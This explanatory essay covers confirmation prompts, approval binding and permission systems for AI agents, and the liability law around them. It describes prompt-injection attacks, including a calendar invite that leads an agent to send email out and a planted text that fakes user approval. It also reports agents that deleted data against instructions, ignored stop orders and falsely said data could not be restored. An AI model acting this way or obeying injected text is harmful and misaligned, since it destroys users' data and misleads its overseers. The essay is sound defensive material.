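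Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 for testing, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled them independently. Their agreement was close, at 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for both data sensitivity and outside effect, where 1 is perfect agreement. People seem to find it harder to agree on risk. When Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement on which actions were too risky to run without asking was only 0.52. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real ones, but the gap supports Yan's choice to have the model describe tools instead of judging them.

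Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model found exactly the right set of action labels for 69.0 per cent of them and the right main action for 90.0 per cent. The lower figure matters for safety because the strictest rule can depend on a secondary label. If a tool mainly creates bookings but also charges a card, and the model misses the charge, the user's spending rule never applies.

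The dangerous errors are those that label a harmful tool as harmless, because they let the agent delete or spend against an explicit rule. Wrongly stopping a tool is only a nuisance. Yan simulated a user who forbids one type of action at a time. The system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4 per cent that it should have let through. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses only to 11 per cent, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its wrong labels. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

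The test used ordinary tool descriptions, and deliberately misleading ones could well cause more misses. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Better labels would not solve the problem of "send" either. The model labels the tool once, from its description and without the contents of any call, so the note and the resignation letter get the same label. A user who wants to be asked before the letter is sent must also be asked before the note is sent, and the question protects them only if they read it. In Yan's experiment with users, a person had approved most of the overreach that went through under such rules.

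### When a question is worth asking

The criteria show what makes an action serious, but not when it is serious enough to interrupt someone. A simple rule can help here. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no regulator or product. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user catches a share d of the mistakes, which saves p × d × L and costs c. The rule assumes that the user never rejects a correct action and that fixing a mistake they have caught costs nothing.

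Suppose the agent gets 3 per cent of purchases wrong, the user would notice 60 per cent of those mistakes if asked, and each question costs 50p in time and distraction. For the £600 non-refundable ticket, asking saves an average of 0.03 × 0.6 × £600, or £10.80, so the agent should ask. For the £3 coffee, asking saves about 5p, so the agent should buy it without asking. It would have to get more than a quarter of its coffee orders wrong before asking was worthwhile. At a 3 per cent error rate, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would lose more than about £28.

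This reasoning is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this, then used the expected value of each option to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) places the origin of the question of when to ask in work on the value of information from the 1950s and 1960s.

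Raising the penalty for asking a person can reverse the decision to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a worked example in which a robot has to diagnose why its grip failed and may ask a person for help. If asking carries a penalty of 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnoses are right less than 82 per cent of the time. The threshold falls to 59 per cent at 3 units and 24 per cent at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

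The most troublesome quantity is d. Suppose the user could also buy the ticket themselves, without error, at a cost of £10 in time and effort. The expected cost of each option is then:

| Chance that the user notices a mistake (d) | Agent buys without asking | Agent asks first | User buys the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £18.00 | £7.70 | £10.00 |
| 30% | £18.00 | £13.10 | £10.00 |
| 3% | £18.00 | £17.96 | £10.00 |
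| 0% | £18.00 | £18.50 | £10.00 |

As d falls towards zero, asking the user is no longer worth the 50p it costs, so under the rule the agent should not ask. The agent still should not buy the ticket on its own, because the purchase is as risky as before and the confirmation no longer works as a safeguard. Once the user would notice fewer than about 47 per cent of mistakes, the best option is for the agent to prepare the purchase and leave the buying to the user.

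*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can check a stored fact before relying on it. When little is at stake, the agent should act without checking. When the potential loss is larger, a check can be worthwhile. Past a certain point, however, no answer from an unreliable check would justify acting, so the agent should abstain without checking.

The value of d also depends on how often the agent asks. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20 per cent. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 64 per cent of all actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of dangerous actions through. These results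 follow from the assumed decline in reliability and were not measured in real people.

But if something like it holds, c should include the harm a question does to later questions. A coffee prompt that lowers d for the ticket by two percentage points adds 36p to the expected loss on the ticket, about seven times what the prompt saves.

### When single actions mislead

The rule, like most permission settings, applies to one action at a time. Two hundred coffees cost as much as the ticket and carry the same expected loss of £18, yet none of them triggers a confirmation request. Asking about each one would take £100 worth of the person's attention. It makes more sense to ask once, when the total reaches a limit. A limit also helps if the mistakes share a cause, such as the agent misreading a single order as a daily one.

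*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of limit. The system extracts limits from the user's request, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. It also counts the agent's tool calls, and if the count is higher than in 95 per cent of past runs of similar tasks, it holds the next call and tells the agent to reconsider.

The system was designed mainly to defend against attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. For example, a planted log entry might get an agent to restart a service over and over. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system cut successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent without making the agent less useful. The results don't show how well such limits would catch overspending by an agent that isn't under attack.

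Different steps that are each harmless can also cause harm in combination. The Model Context Protocol post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. For example, an attacker can put instructions in a calendar invitation, and an agent that reads it may then search the user's email and send the results to the attacker. The risk of searching email depends on the other steps, so a label on the search tool can't establish whether a search is dangerous.

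A system can deal with this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software moves every action that could send information out into R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs by an older model. It would have asked the user in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have asked in 18. It needed only nine more questions across 1,209 ordinary runs. It caught the 11 extra attacks because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which many systems would count as just reading.

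An action's class can also change with the scenario, even when the tool and the sum stay the same. If the £600 fare can be cancelled for £20, a wrong booking that the user spots in time costs £20 instead of £600. Asking then saves only 36p, less than the 50p a question costs, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking. If the user is driving, a question costs far more than 50p, so it may be better to wait.

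The *SAFETY SENTRY* instructions also let the agent use its memory of a user to grade borderline actions, in either direction. If it remembers that the user prefers caution, it can ask before an action it would otherwise take automatically, and if it knows which Anna the user usually writes to, it may not need to ask. The agent must not use memory to fill in a missing safety-critical detail or to replace confirmation of an irreversible, high-impact action. Because the grade depends on so much context, it has to be worked out when the agent makes the call, and Yan's stored labels can only be a starting point.

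### What the rule cannot price

Some losses can't be measured in money. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) reports experiments in which people weighed their uncertainty together with the costs of the available actions when deciding whether to ask a question, much as the rule does. But it also notes that an overly long answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and it leaves how to compare such costs to future work. Averages also don't show how much a loss would matter to a particular person. An expected loss of £18 on the ticket means a small chance of losing £600, which one traveller would hardly miss and another needs for the rent.

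The rule also leaves out losses to other people unless someone adds them to L. For example, the user may lose nothing when an agent shares a friend's number, so the rule would not require the agent to ask first.

A harder problem is that some decisions matter because the user makes them. Suppose an agent could predict exactly what someone would write to a bereaved friend. The chance of a mistake, p, would be zero, so under the rule, the agent would send the letter without asking. But the friend would value the letter because its author had sat down and thought about them. Asking for approval would not help much, because the user would be approving a finished letter rather than writing one. A decision like this has to be reserved for the user before the rule is applied.

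## How a second confirmation works and what it binds

Suppose the agent is ready to buy a £600 non-refundable ticket for the wedding. The user authorised the trip when they gave the agent the errand, so the second confirmation concerns only this payment. In a careless design, the agent asks "Shall I pay?" in the chat, the user types "yes", and the agent makes whatever payment call it generates next, with nothing linking that call to the "yes".

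UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for people who program their own agents, describes a sequence that does connect them. Applied to the ticket, it works like this:

1. The agent prepares the payment without making it. It fills in a structured record with the airline, the passenger, the flights and dates, the total and the refund terms.
2. Software outside the model holds the request. It checks that the record is complete, that the flights exist and that the agent may ask for a payment at all. A request that fails these checks never reaches the user.
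3. The software shows the user the payee, the sum, the dates and the terms. It should take them from the record itself, because the agent's own summary could leave something out.
4. The user approves. The software stores the approval with a fingerprint of the record, the user's identity, an expiry time and a single-use number.
5. Just before paying, the software compares the record with the fingerprint and checks the facts behind it again, such as the fare and whether the user already has a ticket.
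6. If everything matches, it uses up the number and pays once. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new record for the user to look at.
7. It keeps a receipt with the airline's booking reference, and checks with the airline that the booking exists.

If the user doesn't answer, the software has to treat the silence as a refusal. The user may then lose a cheap fare because they were at dinner, but an agent that went ahead after ten minutes without a reply would be making the decision without them.

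The check works best in the system that carries out the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends that payment systems enforce payment limits and that code repositories block unsafe changes themselves. If an agent can also buy from the airline's website through a browser with a saved card, it needs a check there too.

### Why approval attaches to one action

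The fingerprint in step 4 is a hash, a short string that software calculates from the record. Changing £600 to £601 gives a different string, so the software can detect any alteration by calculating the hash again. The user never has to see the hash.

A goal such as "book my trip" can't have a useful fingerprint, because it leaves the agent to find the payee, the sum and the dates. In an example from OpenAI, a company's agent is processing invoices when it notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing it would help the agent keep processing invoices, and both the vendor and the amount may be within its limits. But the renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked for. Someone who had approved the goal would seem to have approved the renewal as well.

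Even approval of a specific command can allow more than the person agreed to. In an invented example, an office manager agrees to delete customer records with no activity since 2020, and the screen shows 300. Before the deletion runs, a faulty import resets the activity dates of most customers, and the same command now matches 30,000 records. A fingerprint of the command would still match because the command has not changed. The recheck catches the problem only if the record of the approval includes the list of 300 customers or a fingerprint of that list. A count alone would be weaker because the command could later match 300 different customers.

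The UT Austin lecture describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit wiped live data on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone. A person asked to approve the command it ran, "npm run db:push", would have learned very little from that text. They would have needed to see the changes it was about to make to the database. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The receipt in step 7 therefore has to come from the affected system, not from the agent's account of what it did.

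The expiry time and the single-use number prevent an approval from being used too late or more than once. The lecture suggests an expiry time of 15 minutes. Without a limit, an approval for the plane ticket could still work next week, after the user had agreed to travel with a friend by train. The single-use number matters most when something breaks. If the airline's site fails to respond, the agent may try again, and a reusable approval could pay for two tickets. If the approval is single-use, the software refuses the second attempt and has to find out what happened to the first.

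Fares change, so an approval for an exact price can stop matching the ticket. If the fare rises to £604 while the user is reading, the user has to confirm again. A sensible compromise is to let them approve "up to £620" for the same flights. The limit then becomes part of the record, while the payee and the dates stay fixed. The fare could still change in the short time between the last check and the payment, and only the airline can prevent that, by holding the fare.

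### Why an instruction in the chat is not enough

Summer Yue, the Meta safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails, had relied on an instruction to "Confirm before acting". Her posts, quoted in Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, say the agent then raced through her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Krebs on Security (2026), her screenshots show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

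The instruction that the agent lost and the orders to stop both failed as controls. Both were just text sent to the model that was doing the deleting. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked from her phone.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from a small test inbox to the real one. However long she ran the test, she could not have learned from it whether the agent asked for confirmation because it was following an instruction or because the software required it to ask. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until the instruction fails.

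If the model decides what counts as a typed "yes", an attacker could fake approval by putting "the user has approved this payment" in an email that the agent reads. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence and says that untrusted content should never authorise a consequential action. In the UT Austin sequence, the approval therefore comes from a logged-in user through software that the model can't write to.

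### Stronger channels

This assumes that the screen shows the real record and that a person presses the button. Malware on a phone could display one payee and submit another, and an agent that operates the screen might press "Approve" itself.

In 2018, Google introduced a defence against this in Android 9. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) explained that an app could hand a transaction to a "Trusted UI", a display that runs outside the main operating system in a protected part of the phone's hardware. If the user confirmed, the hardware signed the message with a key that never left it, and the bank could check the signature. Planned uses included money transfers between people. Insulet, an insulin pump maker, demonstrated a version in which patients confirmed their dose.

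The steps for confirming a bank payment resemble those for the ticket. In Android's developer documentation for *ConfirmationPrompt*, the bank first sends the phone a single-use number. After the user approves, the phone returns the number and the exact text shown on the screen under one signature. The bank must compare that text with what it expected before it pays, because the user approved only the text.

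Android Protected Confirmation was never widely adopted, and Android's developers at one point set out to retire it. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of the code change, explains that few app developers used the feature and that phone makers had to write and maintain their own display code for the protected hardware, which was expensive. Android's developers later withdrew the change to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", according to OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*. The documentation, last updated in February 2026, still describes the feature and doesn't say it has been retired. It warns that the feature can be unavailable for many reasons, including missing hardware and running accessibility services. These services include screen readers for blind people and some software that taps the screen for its user.

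Designing a phone agent around this feature today would therefore be unwise. A more common alternative, according to the code change, is a signing key that the phone unlocks only after the user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The code change describes this as less secure. Authentication shows that the user was present, but malware could still have changed what they saw.

Banks offer another channel that the agent doesn't control. EU law requires strong customer authentication for payments, usually two separate proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint scan. For online payments, the rules also tie the authentication to a particular amount and payee, so changing either one invalidates it. The fingerprint of the record works on the same principle. The choice of channel still matters, because a compromised phone can intercept codes sent by text message, as Danisevskis notes.

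A bank can't check most of what could go wrong with the ticket, though. It can see that £600 is going to an airline but doesn't know when the wedding is, so the traveller can correctly complete the bank's approval for a flight on the wrong weekend.

### Approving a task instead of each step

Approving every step this way would be tiresome. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) expect people who face a stream of low-level requests to turn on automatic approval. With their system, PAuth, the user approves the task once, and PAuth then accepts only the operations that the task implies.

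The design is meant to replace OAuth, a common standard for letting one program access a user's account with another. OAuth can give an agent permission to make transfers, but it doesn't limit that permission to a specific transfer, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A spending limit doesn't solve this either, because an agent with a $500 limit could pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

In the main example, a user with a Citi credit card asks the agent to use a Chase account to pay a quarter of the card balance if it is over $1,000. The user signs this text, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the transfer, called a slice. The slice specifies that the recipient is Citi, the amount is the balance divided by four, and the balance must exceed $1,000.

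Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the figure and its source. The agent can pass the envelope on but can't forge one. Chase checks the signature, uses the balance to calculate the transfer amount, $300, and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

This is approval of exact actions rather than of a goal, and it works only because the banks can calculate each action from the text. When the text leaves something to judgement, the software inserts a placeholder that no real value can match, and the user gets a question.

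The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, travel, shopping and office work. With the original wording, 71 ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file or message for it, and they ran once the researchers had written the details in. PAuth also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. These results are strong, but no users took part and, as the researchers acknowledge, the tasks were mostly clear and self-contained. When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user about it. If an attack changes $300 to $301, PAuth asks the user to approve $301, which a busy person could easily do.

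The wedding errand would work less well than the Citi payment because "Book my trip to my cousin's wedding" doesn't give the date, and choosing a good flight takes judgement. PAuth has the agent look up such details first, rewrite the task with the new values highlighted and ask the user to sign that version. The user then reads one precise text at the start instead of five requests along the way. This should take less attention, but the researchers say their security depends partly on users reading every task carefully. If the user overlooks a wrong date at that stage, every later check will enforce it.

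PAuth also requires each service to see the text of the task to check it, so the airline could learn what the user plans to write to the cousin. It doesn't stop a balance from changing between the reading and the payment, or an agent from reusing an authorised call in another session, so the services have to prevent both themselves.

### Whom the click binds

If the agent does buy a ticket for the wrong weekend, the user will want to know whether the contract holds.

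One view is that an agent is a tool and its acts are the user's. According to Ning's report of the Fudan seminar on AI agents, Zhai Wei, a law professor in Shanghai, argued that today's agents have no strong will of their own, so what they do on instruction expresses the user's will. Another speaker found similar reasoning in a recent American case, in which an appeals court lifted Amazon's preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon's site. The court reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's servers and the agent was the user's tool. But the case concerned a law against computer intrusion, so it doesn't establish that users must pay for whatever their agents order.

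Bao Dingyurui, a scholar at Renmin University, would treat an agent's declarations as the user's own, except perhaps where major personal or property interests are at stake. Li Shigang found this exception too vague, and the ticket example shows why. A £600 loss is major for someone who needs the money for rent, and the airline has no way of knowing that. It is also unclear whether the exception would make the contract void, let the user cancel it, or suspend it until the user agrees.

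A second confirmation could make the exception more workable. The law might bind the user to an agent's purchase above a fixed sum only if the user has separately confirmed it. An airline can check a price and a signed confirmation, but it can't look into a customer's finances. Nobody at the seminar is reported to have proposed this rule, and there would still be no clear threshold for personal interests.

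European law gives the user more grounds to object. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an agent has no legal personality and that the one consenting is always a person. The agent's click binds the user if it falls within the authority the user gave and the seller followed the rules for online contracts, which include a chance to review, correct and confirm the order. If the agent goes beyond its authority, the seller generally can't enforce the contract unless it had good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to act, which is known as apparent authority.

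If only the agent sees the review page, the user has had no real chance to correct the order. A second confirmation with the same details would give them that chance.

The EU's updated digital identity rules may help provide evidence of an agent's authority. They provide for a digital wallet that can hold statements such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a seller can verify. Rida expects this to arrive gradually. An airline could use such a statement to see that a £600 purchase exceeded the agent's authority, but not to detect a wrong date.

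Applied to the ticket, the approaches might come out as follows. No court has settled these cases, and the details would matter.

| Approach | The agent bought it without asking | The user confirmed a screen showing the wrong dates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool | The user must pay | The user must pay |
| Bao's rule with the exception | The user must pay, unless £600 counts as major | Unclear, because the exception has no defined effect |
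| European rules as Rida describes them | Probably not enforceable, unless the airline can rely on apparent authority | Probably enforceable, unless the user can show an excusable mistake, fraud or duress |

The last row shows the legal effect a confirmation can have. Nobody asked for a flight on that weekend, so the purchase went beyond the errand, but the user may have authorised it by confirming it.

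### Protection or a transfer of blame

Whether this is fair depends partly on how well confirmation works. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent gets 3 per cent of purchases wrong, which gives an expected loss of £18 on a £600 ticket. Suppose the law followed the last row of the table, so that the airline or the agent's provider bore the loss on an unconfirmed mistake and the user bore it on a confirmed one. Leaving aside the time a question takes:

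- If the user notices 60 per cent of mistakes, asking cuts the total expected loss from £18 to £7.20. The user now bears all of it.
- If the user notices 3 per cent, asking cuts the total from £18 to £17.46. The user bears all of that too.

The question prevents most of the harm in the first case and almost none in the second, and in both it shifts the rest to the user. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the user bears the £18 anyway, and a question can only reduce it. So a company can use confirmations to shift blame only where the law would otherwise have protected the user, and it gains most when people don't read them. That is a realistic worry, since people in Yan's experiment had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under standing rules.

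A user who clicks to confirm may still be able to contest the result. Rida points out that EU law bans interfaces that manipulate users into a choice, and that a screen that pressures the user can support a claim of fraud. If the agent exceeded clear instructions, the provider may be liable under its contract with the user or under product liability rules that now cover software. But the user has to bring the claim and produce the evidence, which few people would do over £600.

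The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers only limited help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds some of its principles useful. A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes must ask for clarification, as the booking agent should have done about the date. But the usual ways of enforcing these duties fail because an AI agent has no salary, reputation or freedom to lose, and its errors often come from incompetence, which rewards and penalties don't fix. People also can't closely monitor an agent that works much faster than they do, and doing so would reduce the benefit of using it. Kolt therefore considers human oversight inadequate on its own.

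Applying agency law naively could make things worse. A principal's liability for harm to others tends to depend on how much control they have over the agent, so companies that operate AI agents could escape liability by controlling them less. They could then blame the algorithm, which Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has called "accountability laundering" (Ahmed). A badly designed confirmation also gives them the excuse that the user agreed.

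Kolt would allocate liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. If an agent books flights for the wrong weekend, the answer depends on what the confirmation screen showed. If it showed the flight dates prominently next to the date of the wedding, the user could have caught the error in seconds, and it seems fair that they bear some of the loss. If it showed only "Pay £600 to the airline?", the provider was in a much better position to prevent the mistake. The provider is also in a much better position to prevent problems the user can't check for, such as a hidden instruction in an email that steers the agent to a particular seller.

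Under OpenAI's guide, the person or organisation that deployed the agent is responsible for the outcome. This makes sense for a company with a security team, but less clearly for a consumer who turns on an assistant that someone else built, runs and updates, and who can't redesign its confirmation screens.

To apply Kolt's test, a court would need to know what the user saw. The receipt should therefore include the exact text on the screen and the time it was displayed, as well as the payment. The user should get a copy, because the provider would otherwise hold the only evidence of whether its question was adequate.

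## Standing rules, predicted permissions and automatic review

Developers have three main ways to ask users less often, so that prompt fatigue doesn't undermine second confirmations. The user can set rules in advance, software can predict how the user would answer, or a second model can review each action in the user's place.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | How it tends to fail |
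|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | The user's rule and the details of the call | Allow, ask or block | The user, in advance | The rule doesn't fit a case that the user didn't foresee |
| Predicted permission | The user's past answers and other people's | A guess at the user's answer, with a confidence score | The prediction software, unless it passes the question on | The guess is wrong, or repeats a mistake the user tends to make |
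| Automatic review | The user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed action | Approval or a block | A model that the product's developer chose | The request never said what was off limits |

### A rule for spending

Suppose the person travelling to the cousin's wedding gives the agent this rule:

- Allow payments of up to £30 for food and local transport, to a total of £100 a week.
- Ask about every other purchase of up to £700.
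- Never spend more than £700 at once, send money to a private person or start a subscription.

The £30 limit is close to the £28 above which the earlier calculation found that asking the user was worthwhile. Software between the agent and the payment service checks every payment against the rule. It lets a £3 coffee through and asks for a second confirmation for the £600 ticket. If food and buses have already cost £98 this week, another coffee would exceed the weekly total, so the software asks first. If the agent tries to send the cousin £50 as a present, the software blocks the payment, and the user has to send the money themselves. A £5 monthly subscription to a coffee app fits the first line of the rule but breaks the third, so the software has to apply the stricter line.

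The rule can only use what the payment call contains. A free trial that becomes a subscription next month costs nothing today, and the software can recognise it only if the shop marks it as recurring. The rule checks the price and the type of shop but not whether the user wanted the purchase, so the agent could buy a £25 lunch that nobody asked for.

Many products create rules from the user's answers instead, by offering "always allow" next to "allow once". The user doesn't have to think ahead, but one answer is weak evidence for a general rule. Yan cites simulations with a system called Janus in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

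The user can also write the rule in ordinary language. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which the user can ask to let the agent see their calendar for July, and a model turns the request into a formal permission for the user to check. However, permissions can overlap, so if the user deletes one, a broader one may still give the agent the same access. The user has to keep track of these overlaps.

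A rule also needs software that enforces it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks. By default, these frameworks control which tools an agent can use but don't authorise individual calls. With such a framework, an agent either can make payments or can't, and the developer has to add any check on the amount.

### Enforcing rules on individual calls

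*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the tool's name and the values in each call. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information about the task.

Ordinary software then decides whether a change needs approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

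A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A rule change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. A logic solver checks this for every possible input. Suppose the agent may pay one airline up to £700. Lowering the limit to £650 would take effect automatically. Lowering it to £650 and adding a second airline would need approval, because the agent could not pay that airline before.

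This matters when an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent has to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, but one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The instruction might mislead the model that proposes the rules into proposing permission to send email. That permission would be an expansion, so it could not take effect without approval.

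On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Progent reduced the success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o, an older model. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test to simulate a careless user, so the reduction came from the rules the model wrote, not from the approval step. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes were expansions, so the reviews need not take much attention. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task needs, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular seller's product.

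Conleash, the system that Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present in *Options, Not Clicks*, narrows "always allow" by having the user choose a boundary when they approve a call. The boundary specifies where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A later call runs without confirmation only if all four fall within a boundary that the user has approved. Someone who lets an agent search a sales folder doesn't have to confirm later searches of that folder, but does have to confirm a search of the whole home directory.

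Users can also set prohibitions that later approvals can't override, such as never sending outsiders a file that isn't in a project folder. Conleash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so the agent can't get around the prohibition by compressing a file before emailing it.

In a study with 16 people, participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3 per cent when "always allow" covered a whole tool. This small study suggests that people are more willing to give lasting permissions when these are narrow. Conleash also enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The three it failed to enforce were vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

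Conleash depends on a model to describe each call in terms of the four parts. The software then applies fixed rules to that description, so if the model describes a deletion as a harmless edit, the software compares the wrong description with the boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that their rules can't express time limits. Conleash therefore couldn't enforce the £100 weekly total.

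Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, deal with an earlier question, which is what access an agent should request in the first place. Services such as Gmail group their operations into "scopes", and a user grants access to a whole scope at a time. Scopes often overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one route through the scopes can authorise 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and solves an optimisation problem:

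minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), so that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the plan

Here x(s) is 1 if the system chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost depends on how many operations the scope permits. The user can then refuse the chosen scopes or allow them once, for the current session or always. If a planted instruction leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the plan needs a broader scope, so the system prompts the user for permission.

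*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie for best, the software has to pick one, and the user might have preferred the other.

A bigger weakness is that MiniScope doesn't distinguish between actions within a scope, so a scope for payments would cover both the coffee and the £600 ticket. Zhu and colleagues accept this in exchange for fewer requests to the user. For the spending rule, MiniScope could limit which services the agent reaches, but a system like Progent would have to check the amounts.

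### Predicting the user's answer

Rules still require users to think about what they want. Wu and colleagues studied whether software could learn a user's preferences from a few answers. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants first chose the tools and data it would need for several requests. They then answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, choosing "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

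Several factors influenced the answers:

- The area of life mattered. People chose "always share" for 55.6 per cent of entertainment requests but only 22.2 per cent of financial ones.
- So did the sensitivity of the data. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1 per cent of the time, even though the task needed it.
- Within travel, they chose "always share" for 43.9 per cent of calendar requests and 17.8 per cent of requests involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.
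- Older participants gave fewer lasting permissions, and people who were more familiar with AI shared more.

About 85 per cent of people either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and in smart home requests, compared with between 32 and 44 per cent in shopping, finance and travel.

Participants were also more cautious when the assistant made a mistake. For requests that included unnecessary data, 74.4 per cent chose "always share" at least once, compared with 82.8 per cent for correct requests, and 78.8 per cent chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0 per cent. The lower figure for "always share" may partly reflect the design, because people answered fewer questions with mistakes and so had fewer chances to choose it. That can't explain the higher figure for "never share". But the study compared answers to different questions, so it doesn't show whether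 people remain cautious after a mistake.

The prediction system combines collaborative filtering with a language model. Collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films, finds people whose past answers resemble the user's and looks at what they chose. The system passes the most confident of these recommendations to the language model, along with the user's own past answers, age, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The language model then predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score.

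The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, but 69.3 per cent of the answers in the data were permissions, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right that often. Without any of the user's past answers, the system scored 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than that program. Answers from one to four earlier requests raised the score to 77.7 per cent. The system's most confident predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time but covered only 25.9 per cent of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

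Wu and colleagues also limited the test to "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total. In the rest, people had asked to decide again next time. The accuracy figures therefore describe cases where the user wanted a lasting answer, and provide little evidence of whether the software can recognise when someone would rather be asked.

Even a perfect prediction of the user's answer might not protect them, because software that learns from people's answers will share too much if they do. No participant gave appropriate answers throughout, and when people wrongly believed a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time.

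The study covered sharing data, not actions such as paying or deleting, so it can't show how well software would predict approval of a £600 ticket. But its results for payment details are not encouraging. The system correctly predicted whether the user would share them only 59.1 per cent of the time, and in most of its errors it withheld details that the user would have shared.

### Letting a second model review the action

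An automatic reviewer judges each action against the user's request, so it needs no history of the user's answers. Coding agents offer this as "auto mode". *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

The agent proposes an action, and the product sends it to the reviewer with some of the context. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools returned. Their short first stage lets through calls that look safe, and a second stage reasons about the rest before deciding. The Codex reviewer also sees shortened tool results and can look things up without changing anything. If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. Otherwise the agent gets a notice and can try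 something else or report back to the user.

Yang and colleagues tested the reviewers on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task has a fixed set of things the agent may change. The reviewers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions outside that set and blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of the permitted ones. None of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, though the samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

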